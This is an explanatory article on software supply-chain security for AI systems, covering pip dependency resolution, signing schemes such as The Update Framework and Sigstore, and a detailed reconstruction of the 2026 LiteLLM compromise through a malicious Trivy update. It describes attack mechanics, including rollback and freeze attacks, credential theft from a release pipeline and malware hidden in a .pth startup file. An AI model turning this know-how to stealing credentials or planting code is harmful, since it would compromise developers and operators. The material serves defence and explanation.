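# Insecure updates and recurring vulnerabilities in AI software

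## What an AI system installs and updates

Insecure updates and recurring vulnerabilities are two security problems in the software that AI systems run on. An update is insecure if the people installing it cannot check who made it, or can but don't. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. It recurs when a fix misses the cause or when other projects have copied the flawed code, and it persists when operators keep running the old version after a fix exists. All software has these problems, but AI systems are especially exposed because they combine a very large number of separately maintained parts, many of which are new and changing fast.

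*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the software that 48 open-source projects depend on. Together, the projects cover everything from collecting training data to answering users. They list 4,664 packages that they need, a package being a unit of software that a tool can install by name. Those packages need others in turn, which brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects themselves, so they depend on nearly four lines of other code for each line of their own. These figures indicate only an order of magnitude. Few organisations would run all 48 projects, and the total is too low because the study did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ code.

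### The layers that receive updates

The lowest software layer consists of the operating system and the GPU driver, which the operating system uses to control the graphics processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. A driver update that closes a security hole can also change a model's behavior because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a change to one low-level arithmetic routine can alter both how training proceeds and what a finished model outputs. Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to delay driver updates, even security fixes.

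Most of the software above the driver runs in containers. A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program together with, as NVIDIA's *Concepts* puts it, "code, runtime, system tools, system libraries". The GPU driver runs outside the containers, on the host machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the containers to the driver. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes it as a set of libraries and utilities for building and running GPU containers. Because the toolkit is also on the host, an operator who replaces only the container images updates neither the driver nor the toolkit.

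People usually ask for an image by its tag, a readable label such as "latest". The publisher can later attach the same tag to a different image, so the tag is a mutable reference. Images also build on other images, called base images. When NVIDIA patches a base image that an organisation uses for both training and serving, both environments change the next time someone rebuilds them from it.

The container holds a framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which supplies the numerical operations for building and running neural networks. A serving engine such as vLLM loads a model and answers requests over the network. Many organisations add a gateway such as LiteLLM, which gives their applications a single address for reaching several model providers and normally holds the keys to all of those accounts. If an attacker gets malicious code into a widely used gateway library, every request through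 the gateway passes through that code. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the software in this part of the stack as young, quick to change and often running outside hardened production environments.

An operator also downloads the model itself, which comes as a bundle: the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The bundle may also include an adapter, a small extra set of weights that changes the model's behaviour. It usually comes from a model hub, a public server for model files, of which Hugging Face is the best known. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model repository can include code that executes at load time, and simply opening a file in some formats can run code. Downloading a model can thus amount to installing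 software, though people seldom treat it that way. The parts of the bundle also depend on one another, but no installation tool enforces these dependencies. For example, an adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, yet no error appears if someone updates that model.

The last layer, which never reaches users, consists of the tools for building and testing everything else: evaluation software, experiment trackers that record training runs, and the release pipeline, which automatically builds, tests, signs and publishes new versions. These tools hold some of the most powerful credentials in the organisation. A typical credential is an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act under an account without a password. Anyone who copies the token can do the same until it expires or its owner revokes it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a single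 pipeline may hold credentials for the package, model and container registries as well as for the production machines. An attacker who controls one build tool may therefore be able to publish to all of them.

### One upgrade, step by step

Python is the main language of this stack. Most Python libraries come from PyPI, a public server that is the largest Python package index, and the standard tool for installing them is pip. Suppose an engineer runs `pip install --upgrade` with the name of a serving engine but no version number. According to pip's documentation, installation then has four stages. pip reads the request, works out which versions to install, builds any packages that aren't already built, and installs the result.

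At the second stage, the versions pip considers depend on the `--upgrade` option. Without it, the only candidate for an installed package is the installed version, as pip's *Options that control the installation process* explains. With it, pip also considers the other versions on the index and, according to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, starts with the most recent one. By default, the age of a release doesn't affect this order, so pip tries a version published three minutes ago before one that thousands of companies have run for months.

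The serving engine is a direct dependency of the engineer's project because the engineer requested it by name. The packages it requires, and the packages those require, are indirect dependencies. Pip has no complete list of them at the start, so it downloads package files to read what each one requires. It tries the newest version of each package and goes back to an older one when two requirements conflict. In a toy example from pip's documentation, a request for a package named "tea" leads pip to download the newest version of "cup" and then ten older ones to find a version compatible with "spoon". The engineer named only one package, and pip's search determined which versions were installed without anyone reviewing them.

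Under pip's default upgrade strategy, "only-if-needed", indirect dependencies already on the machine stay as they are unless the upgraded package requires a later version. The alternative, "eager", upgrades them all to the latest possible version. An engineer using the default can therefore run `--upgrade` successfully and still have an old library with a known flaw two levels down in the dependency tree. A freshly built container has no installed packages to keep, so pip installs the newest version it can of everything. As a result, the same command can give different results on two machines on the same day, or on identical empty machines a day apart.

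A package can arrive as a wheel, which is a ready-built archive, or as a source archive, which pip has to build first. According to pip's *User Guide*, pip prefers wheels and falls back to source archives when it finds no suitable wheel. Building from source normally runs build instructions that come with the package. This is the first point at which a stranger's code can run, and it runs with all the permissions of the user who started the install. Installing a wheel mostly just copies files into place, and the package's code usually runs only later, when a program imports it.

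An installed Python package can run code without being imported. Each time Python starts, it reads certain configuration files whose names end in `.pth`. These files mainly list folders where Python should look for packages, but according to Python's *site* documentation, Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", whether or not a program ever uses the package that added the file. Deciding not to import a package after installing it therefore gives an engineer no protection. Even using pip to remove the package starts Python, which runs any code hidden in the file.

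Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, begins to retire this mechanism. One reason given in the Python proposal behind the change is that executing such lines at startup "opens a broad attack surface". The lines still run in 3.15, and Python will begin to ignore them in 3.18. Their replacement, a file ending in `.start`, also runs code every time Python starts, but it has to name a particular function, while the old format accepted any code that fitted on one line. That should make startup code easier to find and read, but a malicious package can still use a `.start` file to run its code.

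### Holding a version still

The engineer could have avoided most of this search with a version pin, which is an instruction to install one exact version. In pip, a pin is written as a double equals sign followed by the version number. Pinning only the serving engine still allows the versions of its indirect dependencies to change, but pip can also write a file that pins every installed package. A lock file lists exact versions along with a hash of each file, so the installer rejects any file whose content has changed. Developers can create the lock file once, during development, and then deploy from it without repeating the search.

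A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A commit hash does this for a whole repository, identifying one exact snapshot of its files. On Hugging Face, an operator can request the current files on a model's "main" branch, or use a commit hash to get the same files every time. Container images offer the same choice between a tag, which can change, and a hash.

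A hash shows that a file matches what somebody recorded earlier, but not who made it. A digital signature, which the maker creates with a private key, lets anyone with the matching public key check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. Hashes and signatures reveal little about how a model was made. Two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, an outsider cannot repeat the training and compare hashes, as one can with some ordinary software.

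### Public records of flaws

A reported vulnerability normally receives a CVE record, an entry with a unique number in a public catalogue of known flaws. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that a published record needs a description and at least one public reference, and that many kinds of organisation, including software vendors and open-source projects, can issue the numbers.

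Most records also carry a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, which people group into low, medium, high and critical. The US standards institute NIST used to add its own score to every record. In April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score records that the issuer had already scored, and that it would put off analysing records outside its priority categories. It made these changes because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The severity score an operator sees today may well come from whoever made the flawed software, and a record without NIST's analysis may still describe a serious flaw.

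A high score means that an attack would do a lot of damage or be easy to carry out. It doesn't measure whether anyone is attacking, which CISA tracks in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV list. A flaw is listed only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. A real attempt against a decoy server counts as exploitation, but a published demonstration of an attack doesn't. A listing is therefore good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a flaw is safe. US federal agencies have to act on the list. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, how urgently they must patch a flaw depends on whether it is on the list, whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much damage they could then do.

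### Malicious updates and vulnerable versions

A malicious update is a release containing code meant to harm those who install it, while a vulnerable version is a release with an unintended flaw that an attacker could use. Both are often grouped under "supply chain security", but they differ in when they cause harm. A malicious update can do its damage within a minute of installation, and removing it afterwards does not recover a stolen token. A vulnerable version may do no harm for years. The danger to anyone still using it typically rises once the flaw is public, because attackers then know what to look for.

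AI software commonly depends on package versions with known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language-model projects and the packages they use. Of the projects that had a file listing their dependencies, 75.8% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Half of the packages' vulnerabilities had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months. Among packages with any reported vulnerability, the median share of affected versions was 87.5%, so picking an older release at random is unlikely to avoid the problem. These figures don't show that an attacker could have reached the flaw in each project, and many projects may never call the flawed function.

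Defences against malicious releases and vulnerable versions also differ. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends guarding against malicious releases with a dependency cooldown, a rule that a new version must have been public for a set time before anyone installs it. It recommends finding vulnerable versions with audits, which compare installed versions with lists of known flaws. A cooldown doesn't address flaws in versions already installed, and it delays security fixes if it applies to them. An audit finds only problems that someone has already reported, so it usually misses a malicious release in its first hours.

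In a hypothetical example, two companies use the same gateway library. The first runs it in containers that it rebuilds every night, always installing the newest version. On 1 March the library's maintainers release version 2.4, which fixes a flaw that let anyone on the network read the stored keys. The first company has the fix by the next morning. The second company, which pinned version 2.3 in January, remains open to the flaw until somebody changes the pin in May.

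On 20 March an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's access token publishes version 2.5, which sends every key it finds to an outside server. The package index removes it after five hours, but the first company's nightly rebuild runs during that time and the attacker gets the company's keys. The second company, still on 2.3, never installs the malicious version. The first company installed the attacker's code by following the same policy that had fixed its vulnerability on 1 March, which was to always install the newest version. On both nights, the rebuild found a new release under the right name from the maintainer's account.

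## What it means to verify an update

In the example of the two gateway users, the nightly rebuild accepted the attacker's release because it had the right name and came from the right account. A fuller check covers four properties. Integrity means the file hasn't changed since someone made it or recorded its hash. Authenticity means the file comes from its stated maker. Freshness means the version on offer is the current one, not an old one that someone is replaying. Provenance is a record of which source code and build process produced the file. A valid signature is evidence of integrity and authenticity as long as only the maker can use the signing key, but it isn't evidence of freshness, and usually not of provenance either.

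### An attack on each property

Suppose a maintainer signs a notice that version 2.4 is the newest release and that a particular commit produced it, but leaves out the file's hash. Anyone who controls the download server can put other content under that file name. The notice is genuine, current and correct about the real file's origin, but users still install the attacker's file because they cannot check its integrity without the hash.

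A hash doesn't show that a file is authentic if both come from the same unprotected place. An attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash, so the download will still match. Python users were once in roughly this position. According to *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a proposal for securing downloads from PyPI, PyPI used to publish hashes without requiring an encrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could change packages.

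An attacker can attack freshness without forging anything, by serving version 2.3 after version 2.4 has fixed a flaw in it. The real maintainer built and signed version 2.3. The file is intact and authentic, and its build record is accurate.

In 2008 an attacker broke into a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux company, and obtained valid signatures on several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) report in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that Red Hat believed the attacker never had the key itself, because extracting it from its custom hardware required physical access. Even so, a user's computer would have accepted the files, because it could check only that the signature was valid. A trustworthy record of the files' provenance, meaning their source and how they were built, would have given it a reason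 to reject them.

An update can have all four properties and still be harmful. If an attacker gets malicious code into the official source repository, the provenance record will accurately trace the update to that code.

### Old files with valid signatures

Three attacks work because a signature on an old file stays valid. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an older signed version in place of the current one. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving today's list of packages, so the user never sees later updates. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never on the server at the same time, such as a current serving engine and a two-year-old version of a library it needs.

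None of these attacks requires a signing key. The attacker only has to answer the computer's download requests, either by intercepting traffic or by running a mirror, which is a server with a copy of the official files. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, mostly for Linux, under these assumptions and found that all ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks.

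What else an attacker could do depended on what the distributor had signed. Three of the package managers used no signatures, so an attacker running a mirror could serve any software. Two relied on a separate signature for each package, so an attacker could choose the old version of each package with the most useful flaw. Three others, including Debian's and Ubuntu's APT, relied on a signed list covering the whole repository, so an attacker had to serve a complete set of files from a single past date. Even these three didn't check whether the list was older than the last one they had received.

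Most package managers refuse to replace an installed package with an older one, so rollback attacks work mainly on packages that a computer is installing for the first time. This protects ordinary desktops more than AI systems whose operators rebuild containers from scratch, because an empty container has no installed version to compare with.

Becoming an official mirror was easy. Cappos and colleagues invented a hosting company with a fictitious administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to five Linux distributions. All five accepted the server as a mirror, and military and government computers used it. The researchers served only correct files, but they estimated from the request logs that a malicious mirror could have compromised or crashed hundreds to thousands of computers a week. The estimate is rough because they picked the vulnerable package versions at random and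 couldn't always tell a first installation from an update.

### How The Update Framework works

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a published design for closing these gaps, and work on it began in late 2009. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own file:

- The root file lists the keys of all four roles and each role's threshold, which is the number of different keys that must sign. The root keys stay offline.
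- The targets file lists the hash and size of every file that users can download. It can also delegate part of the work, for example by trusting one library's maintainers to sign for that library alone.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file, so that there is one consistent picture of the repository.
- The timestamp file contains the hash of the current snapshot file. A server signs a new one automatically at short intervals.

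Every file has a version number and an expiry date. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives a practical reason for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate. The timestamp key has to be on a networked machine, where an attacker is more likely to reach it, and separating the files lets the snapshot key stay offline.

A computer that looks for an update goes through these steps:

1. It starts from a root file that came with the updating software and looks for the next version. It accepts that version only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. It repeats this until there are no newer versions, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
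2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number is higher than the last one it saw. If the number is the same, there is nothing new and it stops.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file. It checks the signature and expiry date, and rejects the file if any targets file has gone back to an earlier version or disappeared.
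4. It downloads the targets file, checks that its version is the one in the snapshot file, and again checks the signature and expiry date.
5. It downloads the update itself, stopping at the listed size, and compares the hash. Only then does the installer get the file.

The version numbers block rollback, and the snapshot file blocks mix-and-match. Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can go unnoticed, though they can't force an attacker to deliver an update. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the computer reports a problem within a day. Samuel and colleagues recommend short expiry times for the timestamp file and much longer ones, possibly several years, for the root file, whose keys should come out of storage as seldom as possible. They also point out that an attacker who can set back the computer's clock can make expired files look valid again.

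### One stolen key, then two

Suppose three maintainers of a serving library each hold one targets key, and the threshold is two. An attacker copies one key from a laptop, writes a targets file with the hash of a malicious release, and signs it. The user's computer finds one valid signature where it needs two, and rejects the file. Signing twice with the same key doesn't help, because each key counts only once. The holders of the root keys then sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key, and users' computers get it at step 1. With three keys, the project can also still publish if one maintainer loses a key.

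If the attacker steals a second key, the forged targets file meets the threshold, but users' computers accept only the targets file that the current snapshot file lists. The attacker therefore also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys and a way to answer download requests. Samuel and colleagues warn against relying on this obstacle, since many projects will keep both of those keys on an automated server. If the attacker breaks into that server too, users install the malicious release.

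If its root keys are safe, the project can recover by signing a new root file that replaces every stolen key. An attacker who still controls the server can withhold this file until the old one expires, which may be several years away, so the project also has to regain control of its server.

If the two stolen keys were root keys with the same two-of-three threshold, the damage would be much worse, because the attacker could sign a root file naming their own keys for every role. The specification advises assuming that the attacker has taken over the affected machines, and new root keys have to reach users by some other route. Fedora, another Linux distribution, faced a similar problem after a break-in at its signing server in 2008. It sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which an attacker holding the old key could also have done.

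Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker can do after stealing enough keys to meet the threshold of each role. They called the snapshot role "release", but the table uses its current name.

| Roles whose keys the attacker has | Malicious update | Freeze | Mix-and-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
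| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results depend on the keys being independent. Three keys on one machine under one password give about as much protection as a single key. Samuel and colleagues also assume that the project's internal processes are secure, so their results don't cover an attacker who changes the code before the maintainers sign it.

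The software on the user's computer must also carry out the steps correctly. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, go-tuf, an implementation of the framework, saved new timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before checking the versions of the files they referred to. This weakened the protection against rollback. NIST rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

### What pip checks by default

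In an ordinary download from PyPI, pip connects over an encrypted channel and checks the server's certificate, which stops someone on the network from posing as PyPI. It also compares each file with a hash from the index. Both the hash and the file come from PyPI's infrastructure, so the comparison catches a damaged download but gives little protection if an attacker controls what PyPI serves.

A lock file provides a hash from an independent source, the operator's own earlier record. Pip checks the hash only if the operator supplies it. PyPI's *Incident Report*, published after attackers put malicious releases of LiteLLM on the index in 2026, warns that many engineers treat the output of `pip freeze` as a lock file, although it contains only names and version numbers. Even a proper lock file doesn't help if the recorded release was already malicious, because the hash then matches.

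Neither check lets pip establish freshness without trusting PyPI's servers. PEP 458, from September 2013, would fill this gap by adding The Update Framework to PyPI. PyPI would sign the files that describe its packages, and library developers wouldn't have to do anything. This would protect users against tampering by mirrors and by the network that delivers PyPI's downloads, but not against a break-in at PyPI itself, because some of the signing keys would be on its servers. A later proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign their own releases, but discussion of it stalled until PEP 458 was approved.

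That approval came by mid-2020, after a delay to find funding. In 2024, the abstract of the EuroPython talk *It’s happening* stated that the project "has not made its way into production yet". In February 2026, the proposal's official status was still "Accepted". Python normally changes this to "Final" once a proposal is in place. Even when PyPI publishes the signed files, pip will need new code to check them.

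### Who may publish a release

PyPI checks the uploader's credential before it accepts a file. Traditionally, this is an access token, which PyPI calls an API token. Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required people who publish to use a second login factor, but this protects the account, not a token that someone has already copied from a build machine.

Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, removes the need for a stored token. When a release job runs on GitHub, GitHub gives it a signed credential that identifies the repository and the workflow (the file of instructions for the job). The job passes this credential to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, compares the repository and workflow with those that the project's owners registered, and returns an upload token that expires soon, so a thief has to use it almost immediately. However, an attacker who can run code inside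 the registered workflow doesn't need to steal a token, because PyPI gives that job a valid one. PyPI therefore recommends that a person approve each release before the job can publish.

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects use Trusted Publishing and that more than 20% of the year's uploaded files came through it. Probably fewer than one project in ten uses it, since the index already had over 520,000 packages in April 2024. In a November post, PyPI (2025) reported that the share of files uploaded this way was growing even as total uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025. Other package indexes, including those for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby, have copied the idea, according to the abstract of EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026).

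### Signatures in four registries before 2024

PyPI's upload checks give users nothing to verify for themselves. Maintainers' signatures can, and several public package servers, known as registries, have supported them for years. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many files had signatures between 2015 and 2023 and how many signatures were valid. It compared PyPI, Maven Central (for Java), Docker Hub (for container images) and Hugging Face, counting only packages with at least five versions and using a random sample for Maven Central.

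| Registry | What maintainers sign | Signed, 2023 | Valid among signed, 2023 | Signed, 2015–2023 | Valid among signed, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 94.1% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.1% | 20.2% |

The Hugging Face row isn't directly comparable with the others. A signed commit covers one change to a model's repository, so a model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Of about 2.02 million commits in 2023, 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of all commits, or roughly one in 6,800, had valid signatures. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't check the signatures independently, and the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" mark. PyPI's 2023 figure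 is low partly because PyPI withdrew support for signatures that May.

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures, which very likely explains its 97.1%. Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied the effects of registry policy changes. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the site removed parts of its interface that encouraged it. Signing rose on Docker Hub after a 2019 redesign made information about images more visible. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which malicious updates reached government agencies and companies, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries.

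This is fairly good evidence that policy matters more than publicity, but the study couldn't assign maintainers to registries at random. The comparison is also noisy, since Docker Hub's signing rate changed significantly after PyPI's 2018 decision, which had nothing to do with Docker Hub. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as average to have later releases signed. The researchers infer that starting to sign is the hard part, but it may also be that a few maintainers care about signing and most don't.

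On PyPI and Maven Central, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99% of the invalid signatures in 2023. Keys had expired, their owners had revoked them, or nobody could find them. Some maintainers had signed with a key that had already expired. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its signing tool doesn't upload bad ones.

### Signing without a stored key

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids most of these problems by eliminating long-lived keys. A release job creates a new key pair and sends Sigstore a credential issued by GitHub. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for only a few minutes, that links the public key to the repository and workflow. The job signs the file and discards the private key. A public log records the signature, so anyone can later confirm that the job signed while the certificate was valid. Maintainers have no key to lose or renew,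 but they have to trust GitHub and Sigstore. An attacker who takes over the workflow can still get valid signatures.

Under the PEP 740 standard, PyPI uses this method for attestations, which are signed statements about a file. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that the GitHub credential in Trusted Publishing contains facts about a release's origin, but PyPI can't pass the credential on to users. An attestation puts these facts in a form that PyPI can share, linking the file to a repository, a workflow and a commit. Users can then see which source code a release supposedly came from, which an ordinary signature doesn't show.

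PyPI verifies each attestation at upload. It also offers an interface through which installers can verify attestations again, as PyPI (2024) announced in November of that year. Projects that use Trusted Publishing with Python's official publishing tool for GitHub produce attestations by default. At launch, there were more than 20,000 attestations, and 20 of the 360 most-downloaded packages had them, according to the forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks the latest releases of those 360 packages, which are a poor guide to the rest of the index. Across PyPI, probably no more than about a fifth of new files had attestations in 2025, a rough ceiling based on the share of uploads made through Trusted Publishing.

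### Who performs each check

| Item | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | pip | Every download from PyPI |
| Hash from the index | pip | Every download from PyPI |
| Hash from a lock file | pip | Only if the operator supplies it |
| API token | PyPI | At upload |
| Trusted Publishing credential | PyPI | At upload |
| Attestation | PyPI | At upload; pip doesn't check it by default |
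| Signed files under *PEP 458* | Nobody yet | After PyPI publishes them and pip adds support |

Pip doesn't verify attestations by default, so the share of installations that do is probably very small, though nobody appears to have published a figure for 2025 or 2026. Pip also installs a file that has no attestation, even if all the project's earlier releases had one. An attacker with a stolen API token can therefore upload a malicious release without an attestation, and most users won't notice.

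Attestations can still help people who look at them. PyPI suggests treating a release that didn't come through a project's usual workflow as a warning sign. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations helped responders trace what happened after attackers compromised Ultralytics, a machine-learning library.

Container images can have the same problem. After its 2026 incident, LiteLLM moved to Trusted Publishing and began signing its images with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, gives a command that checks an image against the project's public key, and recommends fetching that key by commit hash because a tag is easier to change. Users have to run the command themselves because downloading the image in the usual way doesn't check the signature.

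## Updates installed without checking who made them

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway library that many applications use to reach their model providers. They used a publishing token stolen from LiteLLM's release pipeline. They could steal it because the pipeline had installed a malicious update to another program without checking who made it. LiteLLM's users then installed the malicious versions without checking who made them.

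### How the attackers got the publishing token

The other program was Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known flaws in code and container images. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the break-in at Trivy to one of its automated workflows on GitHub. Anyone can send a public project a pull request, a proposed change to its code. Trivy's workflow ran code from pull requests with the repository's privileges, including access to its secrets. An attacker used this to steal an access token, then took over the repository and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

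LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. A script installed the newest available version with `apt-get install trivy`, without pinning a version or comparing the file with a hash recorded earlier. Once the malicious version 0.69.4 was out, the next run of the pipeline installed it, and it copied the pipeline's credentials and sent them to the attackers.

The scanner could read several publishing tokens, though it needed none of them. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries as environment variables, which any program running there could read. If the scan had run in its own environment, it would probably have had no publishing token to steal.

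It isn't clear when the token was stolen. A message quoted in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that people on a public security mailing list were already discussing Trivy's compromise on 23 March. LiteLLM therefore had at least a day to replace its credentials, which would have made the stolen token useless.

The Trivy update was not authentic. It came through Trivy's official channel, but Trivy's maintainers did not make it, and the pipeline could not detect this. A signature would have helped little if the attacker controlled the signing process. Pinning the scanner to the previous version, 0.69.3, would have blocked the malicious version, but only because pinning blocks all new versions.

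LiteLLM has since added that pin. The replacement script, as Korolevski and Polkovnychenko print it, specifies version 0.69.3 but still doesn't check a hash, so it would accept a different file with the same version number. Dholakia and Jaff planned to verify the hashes of the pipeline's dependencies.

### The two malicious versions

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no tag or release for either version, according to *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, an AI company that uses the library. LiteLLM's developers found no malicious code in the repository's main branch.

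In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py`, the file behind the gateway server. It ran only if a program imported that file, so developers who used LiteLLM just to send requests to models from their own programs weren't affected.

Version 1.82.8 made the attack much broader by adding a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Every time Python starts, it runs the "import" lines in `.pth` files, a feature meant for packages that need to calculate where their files are. The attackers put their whole program on one such line, which made the file 34,628 bytes long. Every Python program run in an environment with this version installed then started the malware, even those unrelated to LiteLLM.

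Both PyPI and FutureSearch describe the malware as running during installation. That is probably slightly inaccurate, because the Python process that runs pip starts before the new file is in place, so the code would normally run the next time Python starts. The delay makes almost no difference on a developer's laptop. It matters more for a container image, which someone could build on 24 March and first start days later, long after PyPI had removed the release.

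The malware collected environment variables, cloud and database passwords, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys people use to log in to other machines. It encrypted everything and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. If it was running in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, it also tried to read all of the group's stored secrets and install a backdoor on every machine. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that the backdoor checked a server about every 50 minutes for another program to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor or the attackers' copies of the passwords.

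Authenticity was missing here too. The files were intact, and 1.82.8 was the newest version on the index. PyPI had checked the token, but a valid token shows only that the uploader has it. A provenance record would have exposed the problem, because there was no source code that an honest build could have turned into these files.

### How a crash exposed the malware

The `.pth` file contained a bug. It ran the malware by starting a second Python process, which read the same `.pth` file on startup and launched a third, and so on without end. Programmers call this a fork bomb, and it makes a computer unusable within minutes.

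One of the computers belonged to an engineer at FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives the timeline. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, the engineer's code editor, Cursor, restarted a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version. The engineer's own project was safe because its settings restricted LiteLLM to versions below 1.77.3, but the plugin ran in a separate environment where that restriction didn't apply.

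The laptop soon had about 11,000 processes running, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. The restart happened to interrupt the malware while it was writing its backdoor, leaving an empty file. The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first attributed the processes to ordinary developer tools, not malware. By 11:40 they had found the `.pth` file. At 11:58 they downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 into an isolated container, saw that it contained the same file, and reported it to PyPI.

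Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer. Version 1.82.7, which had no `.pth` file, had been online 13 minutes longer than 1.82.8, but FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added a warning about it only at 12:30. Users would have had trouble confirming the problem through the project itself, because hundreds of bot accounts flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and by 13:03 the repository owner's account had closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers also controlled the maintainer's account.

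### How long the versions were online

Published figures for the length of the attack differ almost fourfold. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's download analysis gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25, with 46,996 downloads of the two versions in that time. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. PyPI runs the index, and the FutureSearch engineer's records contradict the shorter times because they show that 1.82.8 was still available at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. The engineer wrote to PyPI at that time, which matches the 1 hour and 19 minutes PyPI measured between the first upload and the first report. Adding PyPI's total to the upload time puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch explains its earlier end time. LiteLLM does tell anyone who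 installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to assume they may be affected, which is a much safer period to check.

The download counts are compatible. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute, while PyPI's total of 119,000 works out at about 780 a minute over the whole attack. Most of the gap is therefore because PyPI's count covers a longer period.

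### How many installs took the newest version

PyPI used its figures to estimate how many people install LiteLLM without holding it at a known version. The calculation compares downloads of the malicious versions with the library's normal traffic:

- LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so that is about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. PyPI uses a value of about 1,700.
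- During the attack, there were 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute.
- Dividing 780 by 2,000 gives 39%, and dividing it by 1,500 gives 52%.

PyPI concludes that about 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the latest version. This estimate is useful but rough, because it compares downloads from late morning to early afternoon UTC on a Tuesday with an average that includes nights and weekends. If LiteLLM's traffic was above average at the time, the true share was lower. Downloads also differ from installs, because company mirrors and security scanners download packages that nobody runs, and a computer with a saved copy can install a package without downloading it again.

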